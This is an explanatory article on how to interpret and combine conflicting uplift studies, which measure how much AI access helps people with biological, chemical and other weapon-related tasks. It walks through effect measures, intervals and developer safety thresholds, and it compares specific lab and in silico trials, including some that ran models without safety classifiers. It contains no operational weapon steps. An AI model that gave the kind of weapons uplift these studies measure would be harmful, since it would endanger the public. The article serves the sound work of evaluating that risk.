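# How to Combine Conflicting Estimates of AI Uplift for Dangerous Capabilities

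## What an uplift study estimates

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes people's ability to complete a harmful task, such as planning a biological attack. Researchers give some participants the AI system and the rest something else, most often an ordinary internet connection, then compare how the groups do. Because the real task would be dangerous, participants usually do a safe substitute.

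Developers also test models without such a comparison. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and in red teaming, testers try to draw harmful output from a model. Both examine the model rather than the person using it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that a red-team exercise usually stops once harmful content appears, so it doesn't show whether a user could use that content or could have found it by ordinary search.

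Uplift is how much AI access changes a person's ability to complete a harmful task, compared with a stated alternative. Nobody can observe how the same person would do both with and without access, because a participant who has done the task with the model cannot go back and do it fresh. Researchers therefore assign people to groups at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything but AI access, so the difference between the group averages estimates the average effect of access.

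If a model greatly helps a few able and persistent people and does nothing for everyone else, the average gain is small, but those few may be the people a security agency worries about. Vaccaro and colleagues see this as one reason why findings on ordinary office or medical tasks carry over badly to harmful ones. Studies of ordinary tasks measure how much a typical user gains, while the concern for harmful tasks is the most a determined person could gain.

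### The estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study estimates. Five choices define the estimand of an uplift study: the people, the AI system, the comparator (what the group without the tested system may use), the task, and the outcome that counts as success. The table below shows invented results for groups of 100 people each. Each row after the first changes one choice.

| Design | Succeed without the AI system | Succeed with it | Ratio | Difference |
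|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, model A, internet as comparator, written plan, plan passes expert review | 65 | 78 | 1.2 | 13 points |
| Same, but trained biologists | 90 | 93 | 1.03 | 3 points |
| Same, but the newer model B | 65 | 91 | 1.4 | 26 points |
| Same, but the comparator is the internet plus an older model | 74 | 78 | 1.05 | 4 points |
| Same, but a laboratory exercise in place of the plan | 5 | 6 | 1.2 | 1 point |
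| Same, but a plan counts only if it has no serious error | 20 | 36 | 1.8 | 16 points |

All six rows could be true at once because each answers a different question. Calling each one "the uplift from AI" in a headline would make them seem to conflict.

Each of the five choices involves more specific choices. A study of novices, for example, has to define "novice". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum and maximum level of expertise for each type of weapon (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). For biology, participants needed at least one completed college-level course in a relevant life science, and could be studying for a biology degree but not have finished it. The study also has to specify the "AI system" beyond naming the model. Vaccaro and colleagues list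 other factors that can change the result even with the same model: the participants' training with it, the tools attached to it, the computing power it may spend on an answer, any further training on specialist material, and the chance to practise over repeated sessions.

One study may also contain more than one estimand. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, divided their participants into three groups. The first group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with its help on the second. The second group wrote plans without the model and then stopped, and the third had the model from the start. The team estimates "generative uplift", the help a model gives in making a plan from nothing, by comparing the third group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two groups. It estimates "revisionist uplift", the help a model gives in improving an existing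 plan, by comparing the first group's revised plans with their own first drafts. No group revised without the model, so the estimate of revisionist uplift also includes whatever a second day of work would have added by itself.

### Ratios, odds and percentage points

Even after the estimand is fixed, the result can be expressed in several ways. In the top row of the table, for example, 65% succeed without the AI system and 78% with it.

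The difference in success rates is 78 − 65 = 13 percentage points. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, or 78 / 65 = 1.2. The odds ratio is the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it, where odds are successes divided by failures. Here it is (78/22) / (65/35), or about 1.9. "13 points", "1.2 times" and "nearly double the odds" therefore all describe the same result, and a writer can make it sound more or less alarming by choosing which one to report.

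These measures do not convert into each other unless the baseline, the success rate without AI, is known:

| Success rate without → with AI | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% → 78% | 13 points | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 5% → 6% | 1 point | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5% → 18% | 13 points | 3.6 | 4.2 |

A rise in the success rate from 65% to 78% and a rise from 5% to 6% both give a risk ratio of 1.2, but if a thousand people tried the task, the first would mean 130 more successes and the second ten. The risk ratio also has a ceiling, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. With a baseline of 65%, the ratio cannot exceed 1.54, and a fourfold effect is impossible in any study whose comparison group succeeds more than a quarter of the time. Odds ratios have no such ceiling, but readers often mistake them for risk ratios, and the resulting error is large when success is common.

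Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a ratio as the main measure, performance with AI divided by performance without it. They argue that because it has no units, it allows comparison between tasks that are scored differently. That seems right for counts of successes or items finished per minute, which have a true zero. It is shakier for grades, where the zero is arbitrary. Gupta and colleagues, for example, had experts grade the accuracy of each plan on an eleven-point scale. If the average grade rises from 5 to 6 on a scale numbered 0 to 10, the ratio is 1.2. If the same scale is numbered 1 to 11, the ratio is 7/6, or about 1.17. A ratio of grades also does not translate into a ratio of successes, since a plan with a grade 1.2 times as high is not necessarily 1.2 times as likely to work. The odds ratio and risk ratio do not apply to average grades unless someone sets a pass mark.

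The ratio cannot be calculated when nobody in the comparison group succeeds, because its denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as infinite and take this as a sign of a capability that people did not have before, which calls for the closest scrutiny. That reading would be fair with an unlimited number of participants, but it is risky in a small study. If the true baseline success rate is 5% and the comparison group has 20 people, the chance that none of them succeeds is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A single success in the AI group would then make the ratio infinite even if the AI had not helped.

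### Intervals, and what "not significant" leaves open

A study with 100 people in each group would have given a slightly different estimate if it had recruited different people. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. A credible interval comes from Bayesian analysis. The analyst states beforehand how plausible each size of effect is (the prior), updates that with the data, and reports a range that contains, say, 95% of the resulting probability. Many people read a confidence interval as if it were a credible interval. The two are often nearly the same when there is plenty of data, but in a small study the prior strongly affects the credible interval, so two analysts with different priors can report different intervals from the same results.

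For the invented 65% and 78%, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 25 points for the difference, and just above 1.0 to 1.4 for the risk ratio. For the laboratory exercise, with 5 successes against 6, the risk ratio is also 1.2, but its interval runs from about 0.4 to 3.8, and the approximation is rough with so few successes. This result is not statistically significant, because the interval includes 1, the value for no effect. But the interval also includes a threefold increase, so the data fall far short of showing that AI made no difference.

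Suppose a model doubles the success rate in the laboratory, from 5% to 10%. A study with 100 people per group would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. Statisticians call this chance the study's power, and here it is so low that a non-significant result is likely even if the doubling is real. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore ask researchers to replace claims of "no significant difference" with equivalence tests, which check whether the effect lies within bounds the researchers set in advance.

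Researchers disagree about where to set the cut-off for statistical significance. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if AI access had no effect, and for the invented 13-point result it is about 0.04. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the conventional cut-off of 0.05 and want studies large enough to have 95% power, because they consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for such experiments, sets a cut-off of 0.005 for novel causal claims. The 13-point result is significant under the first cut-off but not the second. The guidelines also recommend moving away from yes-or-no significance towards reporting effect sizes with intervals. That seems better, since a reader who has the interval has little need to know which cut-off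 the researchers preferred.

### Does "uplift" presuppose improvement?

An interval from 0.4 to 3.8 includes the possibility that AI access made people worse at the task. *Principles and Guidelines* includes the objection that "uplift" implies a gain, whereas a treatment effect may be negative, null or positive. The definitions in use do imply a gain. Gupta and colleagues define material uplift as a relative increase in an adversary's capability, and Vaccaro and colleagues speak of a marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm. But a model can leave its user worse off, for instance by giving confident wrong advice that a search engine would not have given.

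The guidelines also object that organizations use "uplift" inconsistently. RAND, an American research institute, has used it for any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute has reserved "uplift studies" for work on how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks in the real world. According to the guidelines, Anthropic's usage lacks a methodological definition, and OpenAI has rarely used the term, and then only for a change between versions of a model rather than a change in what people can do.

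"Uplift" can refer to a negative quantity, much as economists talk about negative growth without much confusion. But because the name suggests a gain, researchers may report only the upper half of an interval or treat a negative estimate as a failed study. Anyone who later averages the published results will then get too high a figure.

### How developers use the estimates

AI developers are the main users of these numbers. Most large developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out levels of dangerous capability and the precautions to take when a model reaches one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective 8 July) has a threshold for models able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness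 Framework* (2025) places its "High" level at "meaningful counterfactual assistance (relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021)" for novices creating known threats. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a revision was under way, so that wording may change. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets its threshold at "material" uplift beyond publicly available research and existing tools such as internet search.

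These wordings specify only part of an estimand. OpenAI's specifies the people, the comparator and the task. Anthropic's specifies the people and the task but, at this threshold, no comparator. A footnote about the best AI models of 2023 applies only to its separate threshold for novel weapons. The people also differ. A biology graduate has the kind of background Anthropic gives as an example of "basic", but would have been too qualified for the study by Gupta and colleagues.

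Estimates that use different comparators diverge over time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body, explains the case for comparing against a fixed year such as 2021. If the comparator improves along with the models, each new model may seem to add little while the absolute level of capability keeps rising. The Forum also concedes that a fixed year may prove too rigid, and it is hard to use in practice because a control group recruited today searches today's internet. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) accepts that comparison with other available models can be informative, but calls it a slippery slope as the only test, especially for open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw after release.

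None of the three wordings includes a number. The Frontier Model Forum found "significant", "meaningful" or "material" in every threshold it reviewed, and accepted that developers must judge how much is too much. Attempts to define these words more precisely have made little progress. Raman and colleagues define "substantial" as greater than detectable. Gupta and colleagues define "material" as statistically significant and of meaningful magnitude, so whether an effect counts as material depends partly on the size of the study. With half as many participants, the invented 13-point result would no longer be significant, though the model would be no safer. Vaccaro and colleagues offer a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern, but a study of success rates could not find a ratio that high if its baseline were above 20%.

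One reason to leave the number out is that AI is developing so fast. Anthropic admits in its policy that, because of this, it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. But a vague threshold is harder for outsiders to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will tolerate. California's SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation.

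A developer with a finished model still has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. The available studies cover different people, models, comparators and tasks, and their results range from no significant effect to a fourfold one. Raman and colleagues note that even with a single study, the developer would have to choose whether to compare the threshold with the average estimate or with the upper end of the interval. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to use several evaluations, because one alone is unlikely to be decisive, but adds that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough.

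## The main studies and their results

Two controlled uplift studies came out in early 2024, and neither found a significant effect. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) describes a study in which teams played attackers planning a biological attack. Teams were randomly assigned either the internet alone or the internet plus a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Experts then rated how viable the plans were. Gupta and colleagues report no significant difference between 15 teams (p = 0.64). Compared with plans made using the internet alone, plans made with one of the two models tested were rated slightly lower, and plans made with the other slightly higher. Because the study compared whole teams, it had only 15 data points. The models dated from summer 2023, and participants used the public versions,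 so refusals hindered them.

OpenAI's *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024) tested 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students with some background in biology. Participants answered questions about creating a biological threat, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The biologists given GPT-4 used a research version that refused fewer requests. On ten-point scales, they scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than the biologists without it. For the students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. OpenAI did not find the effect statistically significant. Gupta and colleagues list this study among those without a control group, which looks like a mistake, since the internet-only participants were a control group.

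In both studies, models from 2023 gave no help large enough for a study of that size to detect. These results are weak evidence about any model released since.

### Laboratory trials

Participants in a wet-lab study do physical laboratory work, while those in an in silico study answer questions, write plans or do other tasks on a computer, as RAND's and OpenAI's participants did. The two studies that conflict most, one of each kind, appeared in February 2026 and tested models from about mid-2025.

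Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the wet-lab trial, which they report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most (81%) were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so "novice" here means new to the laboratory, not necessarily to biology. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks with safe materials, in 39 four-hour sessions. Together the tasks model the laboratory work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to work out which materials they needed.

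Seventy-seven participants were randomly assigned to a group with internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 participants had internet access with AI tools blocked. Everyone had taken a four-hour course in using language models before learning which group they were in.

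The team registered in advance that its main outcome would be completion of all three core tasks. Staff tested the samples without knowing which group each came from. The team lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had been in which group.

Four of the 77 participants with AI access completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because only nine people finished in total, two more in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

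The team chose the trial's size by assuming that 18.8% of participants would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. Far fewer did, and outside forecasters had also expected much higher rates. The team calculated that the trial as it turned out had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Hong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. That is true of the 153 people in the trial, but it is too strong as a claim about the models' effect, because the interval includes a 2.6-fold increase.

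Results on the separate tasks look somewhat better for AI, with the AI group succeeding more often in four of the five. The largest difference was in cell culture (keeping a batch of cells alive and growing), where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (risk ratio 1.25, p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). That second comparison leaves out everyone who dropped out, so the two groups may be less comparable than random assignment made them. The team also did not correct for the number of outcomes it tested, and all of its p-values are one-sided, meaning they test only for a benefit from AI.

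Participants with AI also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached each of 21 steps. In cell culture, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. A longer trial might have turned this early progress into more completed tasks, but it may not have. The one step where the AI group fell behind was the last step of the molecular cloning task, which every participant had to complete to finish the core sequence.

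Since so few people finished, the team afterwards fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. The model treats the effects of AI on the tasks as related, estimates their centre and spread, and pulls each task's estimate towards the centre, most strongly where the task has few successes. It also allows for differences in participants' skill. In this model, the risk ratio for the core sequence rises from 0.79 to 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), because the estimate now draws on results from tasks on which the AI group did better. For a "typical" task, meaning a hypothetical new one of the same general kind, the estimate is 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

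The 1.42 estimate uses much more of the data than the 0.79 estimate and is probably the better guide to how much the models helped on a single task. But the team devised the analysis behind it after seeing the results, and it assumes that results on each of five rather different tasks are informative about the others. Other versions of the statistical model gave similar pooled estimates. Hong and colleagues conclude from the upper end of the interval that an effect above 2.6-fold is unlikely. That conclusion applies to the average novice on a typical task with those models, and they warn against using the results to estimate the worst case.

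Sentinel Bio, the Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, funded the trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorized publication. Staff from several AI developers helped design the trial. The funders had no authority over its design or conduct.

Earlier wet-lab studies were very small or short. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a wet lab. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. Each person had two attempts at a routine three-day procedure with harmless bacteria.

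On the first attempt, three of the five participants with o1 completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it, a risk ratio of 3. After two attempts, four had succeeded with o1 and three without it, a ratio of 1.33. Neither ratio is much evidence of the size of the effect. If o1 had made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed on the first attempt anyway, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the first-attempt gap in favour of AI about one time in four. Experts also briefly helped participants in both groups who got stuck, which probably helped the control group catch up.

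Romero-Severson and colleagues say the pilot was too small for statistical significance. They argue that uplift studies should stop aiming for it, because people vary too much and the outcome is too hard to measure, and should instead record in detail how AI helps or fails to help. They also recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, to leave room for improvement. The larger trial illustrates the risk of this. Its core sequence was nearly as hard as they recommend, but few people in the AI group completed it either, so 153 participants produced only nine successes in eight weeks. A hard task can reveal a large effect, but a modest one is hidden when success rates are near zero in both groups. Their suggestion to split the task into segments and record success at each seems sounder, and the step-by-step results of Hong and colleagues are an example of what this can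 add.

### An in silico study with 57 novices

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the fourfold result. "Dual-use" refers to knowledge that serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Most of the team came from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that built several of the tests.

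Ten participants without a scientific background, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Each alternated between tasks with AI access and tasks without it. Another 47 participants with technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding and design tasks, and each typically did one task, either with AI or without. With AI access, participants could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude models and several others, together and as much as they liked. Without it, they had the internet with AI search features turned off. Participants had at least 1.5 hours for each question and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

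According to the abstract, the main result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). In the results section, that interval is for an odds ratio, and accuracy is about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. Those two rates give a risk ratio of about 3.4 and an odds ratio close to 4, so 4.16 is almost certainly an odds ratio. "More than three times as accurate" would have been a safer description, and that is still a large effect.

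Scores were higher with AI access on seven of the eight tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. On a similar test about human pathogens, it rose from 10.4% to 41.3%. The virology score rose by a larger factor (5.4 against 4.0), but the pathogen score rose by more percentage points (31 against 23).

The strict marking on these two tests helps explain why scores without AI were so low. Participants earned credit only if they selected every correct statement and no incorrect one. Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each answer was from the correct one, and participants with AI still came closer, so the strict marking may have enlarged the ratio but did not create the effect.

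The exception was Long-Form Virology, the 13-hour design task, where the average was 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The team had given participants the key scientific paper, and suspects that this removed most of the work that AI could have saved them. That may be right, but the team came up with this explanation after seeing the result. The team also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this task is poor evidence for or against uplift.

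Novices with AI did better than experts using the internet on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The experts scored 22.2% on the virology test and 31.0% on the pathogen test. But they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on those tests, so the comparison doesn't show that a novice with AI would match an expert given the same amount of time.

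The weakest part of the design is the small number of people who took the written tests. Six of the eight tests depend on the same ten participants. Together they answered 206 questions, most of them answered by two people, so the results measure those ten people's performance fairly precisely. It is less clear how well they represent novices in general. Some participants in the study had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which would tend to raise the effect. The ten also alternated between conditions in a fixed order, whereas assignment for the long tasks was random. Alternation does have the advantage of comparing people with themselves.

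Participants knew whether they had AI access, since there is no known placebo for a chatbot. A few found questions from two of the tests online. The team stopped collecting data early for one test and asked participants not to look up answers to the other. The team could not rule out that people used AI when they were not supposed to, but that would have made the measured effect smaller.

The laboratory trial reported a risk ratio (0.79) and this study an odds ratio (4.16), so the two figures are not directly comparable. Converted to an odds ratio, the laboratory result is 0.78, with an approximate interval from 0.2 to 3.0, which overlaps slightly with this study's interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Even so, if both studies had measured the same effect, a gap this wide would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. That figure is rough because the laboratory trial had so few successes. On the ratio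 scale, the most favourable comparison is between 1.42 for a typical laboratory task and about 3.4 for the tests.

### Trials by AI developers

Anthropic has reported a series of trials in its system cards, which describe the capabilities and safety of new models. In a trial for the Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 card (2025), novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Average scores were 2.53 times as high with Opus 4 as with the internet alone, and 1.70 times as high with Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards. They also criticize the uplift trials before their own as extremely small, giving 8 to 10 participants as an example.

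For later models, Anthropic tested people with PhD-level training in biology. Those who used Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) scored 1.97 times as high as an internet-only group on a written task about reconstructing a virus. In a trial with 33 participants for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the average score was 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, a ratio of about 1.7. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

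The successive ratios of 2.53, 1.97 and 1.7 don't show that newer models help less, because the participants and the task also changed. The control group's score also limits how high a ratio can go. With a control group averaging 0.37, even perfect plans from everyone with AI would have given a ratio of only 2.7. All of these are ratios of average scores, not of successes.

Vaccaro and colleagues criticize the uplift studies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as a group for small samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods. They want every study to test people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. The AI-alone condition shows whether people add anything to what the model can do. Zhang and colleagues included this condition, and on many of the tests the models alone scored higher than the novices using them.

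Amazon's three-group study, by Gupta and colleagues, is much larger. Its text gives 527 participants, but the group sizes it lists add up to 531. Participants wrote attack plans in one of four domains (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) using either internet search or an unnamed pre-release model. Each plan's score was based on four to six ratings from experts who did not know whether the participant had used the model.

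The team defined uplift as material if, on at least one of its measures, the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and amounted to at least 10% of the measure's range. Both conditions had to hold for plans written from scratch with the model and for existing plans revised with it. Only the radiological domain met this standard. In the chemical domain, revised plans improved on the operational side, which includes avoiding detection, but the team found no gain in the science. The biological and nuclear domains showed no material uplift.

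These results are only pass or fail, with no overall effect size or interval for any domain, so the study is hard to compare with the others despite its size. Gupta and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons with the Bonferroni method, which requires stronger evidence from each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against using this method in safety research because it can hide real risks, and they ask for the uncorrected p-values as well. The biological result therefore means that no measure met a strict threshold, and a moderate effect is still possible.

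In the same study, experts judged the model's instructions to be at expert level in 19% of the biological cases and 69% of the chemical ones. These percentages don't measure uplift, because they describe only work done with the model. Amazon changed the model's training and content filters in response to the radiological result. It reports that the changed model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the team tested it again.

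The trial in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a different comparator. Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, wanted to know whether its new model, Beam, would add to the risk from models already available. It gave ten people Beam and another ten Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. None of the twenty had a scientific or technical education or had gone beyond undergraduate level. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus, using only the model assigned to them. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm that also worked on Amazon's study, built the scoring scheme with external experts.

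The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without this person, the Kimi average falls to about 1.1. With ten people in each group, the trial is too small to show whether the 56 was luck or whether this was the kind of able and persistent user whom security agencies worry about most.

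Reflection acknowledges the small sample and the outlier but concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial cannot support that conclusion because it had no group without AI. Even if a large trial had found no difference between the models, both could still have helped novices much more than the internet does. The trial does offer slight evidence that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3 for this task, which was the question Reflection set out to answer.

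### The results together

OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Reflection each tested their own model and decided what to publish about the trial. Amazon and Reflection tested pre-release versions, which outsiders could not have tested without the company's cooperation. The other four studies come from outside the companies whose models they tested, although the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues received industry money.

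No two of these studies gave the same task to the same kind of people with the same models and comparator, so every figure in the table depends on a single trial. Amazon's second test comes closest to a replication, but the same team ran it, on a model it had changed. Hong and colleagues have published their analysis plan and code, which should make their trial easier to repeat than most, though another team would still need a laboratory for eight weeks. In the table, "D" marks a developer's study of its own model.

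| Study | Participants | AI system | Comparator | Task and outcome | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Two models of summer 2023 | Internet | Attack plan; expert rating of viability | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 (D) | 50 PhD-level biologists, 50 students | GPT-4 | Internet | Written answers; ten-point grades | Accuracy +0.88 (biologists), +0.25 (students); not significant |
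| Anthropic, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, 2025 (D) | Novices | Claude Opus 4; Claude Sonnet 4 | Internet | Acquisition plan; average score | Ratio 2.53; 1.70 |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5, 2025 (D) | PhD-level biologists | Claude Opus 4.5 | Internet | Written virology task; average score | Ratio 1.97 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 laboratory employees new to wet-lab work | OpenAI o1 | Internet | Three-day wet-lab procedure; completion | First attempt 3 of 5 against 1 of 5; within two attempts 4 of 5 against 3 of 5 |
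| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | Internet | Wet-lab tasks; completion of three core tasks | 5.2% against 6.6%; risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62); post-hoc, typical task 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Several models of mid-2025 | Internet | Eight in silico tests; accuracy | About 5% to over 17%; odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87); risk ratio about 3.4 |
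| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, 2026 (D) | 33 PhD-level biologists | Claude Mythos Preview | Internet | Written plan; average score | 0.64 against 0.37; ratio about 1.7 |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 (D) | 527 people with limited training | Unnamed pre-release Amazon model | Internet search | Attack plans in four domains; expert grades | Material uplift in the radiological domain only |
| Reflection, 2026 (D) | 20 people without scientific education | Beam | Kimi K3 | Written laboratory plan; average score | 0.4 against 6.6; both medians zero |

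## Why the results differ

When two uplift studies disagree, it is natural to ask which one is right. But the gap may be luck, or the studies may have measured different things, in which case both can be right. Anyone who wants to combine the results should first work through four questions:

1. If both studies had measured the same effect, could their results differ this much by chance?
2. Did they have the same estimand, meaning the same kind of people, AI system, comparator, task and outcome?
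3. Could a flaw in either study have created or hidden an effect?
4. Did the researchers report enough for anyone to tell?

Chance comes first because it is easy to check, and if it can explain the gap, no other explanation is needed. Estimands come before flaws because even two perfectly run studies can get very different results if they estimate different quantities. Reporting comes last, though missing details can stop the diagnosis at any point.

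The diagnosis has three possible conclusions. Two studies contradict each other if they had the same estimand and the gap between their results is too large to be explained by chance, so at least one is wrong. They answer different questions if their estimands differ in ways that could produce the gap. Sometimes we can't determine which case applies, because the intervals are too wide or the reports give too little detail.

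The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and the in silico study by Zhang and colleagues both compared novices using mid-2025 models with novices using the internet. The laboratory trial found no significant effect, while the in silico study found that the odds of a correct answer were about four times as high with the models.

### Could chance explain the gap?

Two studies can be consistent even if only one result is statistically significant. Suppose one study finds an odds ratio of 2.0 (interval 1.1 to 3.6) and another finds 1.5 (0.7 to 3.2). Only the first result is significant, but if the true effects were identical, chance would produce a gap at least this wide more than half the time.

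A proper check compares the two estimates with each other. The usual method takes the logarithm of each odds ratio, because the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on that scale. For the in silico study, the logarithm of 4.16 is 1.43, with a standard error of 0.24. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary between repeated studies. For the laboratory trial, the logarithm of 0.78 is −0.25, with a standard error of 0.69. The gap is 1.68, with a standard error of √(0.24² + 0.69²), or 0.73. If the true effects were equal, a gap at least this large, 2.3 times its standard error, would arise about 2% of the time.

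Nearly 90% of the uncertainty in this comparison (measured by the squared standard errors) comes from the laboratory trial, because only nine people finished its core tasks. Running the in silico study again with a thousand more novices would barely reduce this uncertainty.

The 2% may be too low, because six of the eight in silico tests depend on the same ten people and the interval for that study could therefore be too narrow. Doubling that study's standard error raises the figure only to about 5%. Replacing the core sequence with cell culture, the laboratory task on which AI seemed to help most and many more people succeeded than on the core sequence, gives an odds ratio of about 1.8 (roughly 0.9 to 3.5). The chance of a gap as wide as the one between 1.8 and 4.16 is still only about 4%.

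Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but not a negligible one. People compare these two studies because their results look so different, and the most discordant pair among a dozen studies will sometimes differ that much by chance.

### Comparing the studies item by item

| Item | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Could it explain the larger in silico effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
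| Outcome | Completing three laboratory tasks | Accuracy on questions, coding and design tasks | Yes |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions, unlimited attempts | 1.5 to 13 hours per task, one final answer | Yes, if the internet group catches up over time |
| Participants | Mostly undergraduates, half from biological subjects | Ten people without a scientific background (written tests), 47 with technical backgrounds (coding and design) | Possibly |
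| Training with AI | Four-hour course for everyone | Some had tested models or written prompts before | Possibly |
| Assignment | Random | Alternating (written tests), random (coding and design) | Possibly, but probably not by much |
| Models | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | The same companies and others | Unlikely |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | Ordinary safeguards on | No, this should have made the effect smaller |
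| Success without AI | 6.6% (core tasks) | About 5% | No |

If safeguards made any difference to the in silico effect, they reduced it. The reduction was probably small, since 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that these participants reported little difficulty, but not mentioning a problem is weaker evidence than saying there was none.

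Baseline success was about the same in both studies, so it does not explain the gap between the main results either. It did limit the risk ratio for cell culture, where 55.3% succeeded without AI. Even if everyone with AI had succeeded at that task, the ratio would have been only 1.8.

The most obvious difference is the outcome each study measured. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, interprets the in silico result as evidence that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That is plausible, but the difficulty of physical work doesn't by itself reduce the ratio of success rates with and without AI. Suppose a novice needs both correct instructions and the manual skill to follow them. If AI raises the chance of having correct instructions from 20% to 60%, and one novice in ten can follow them, completion rises from 2%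 to 6%. The gain is 4 percentage points instead of 40, but the ratio is still 3.

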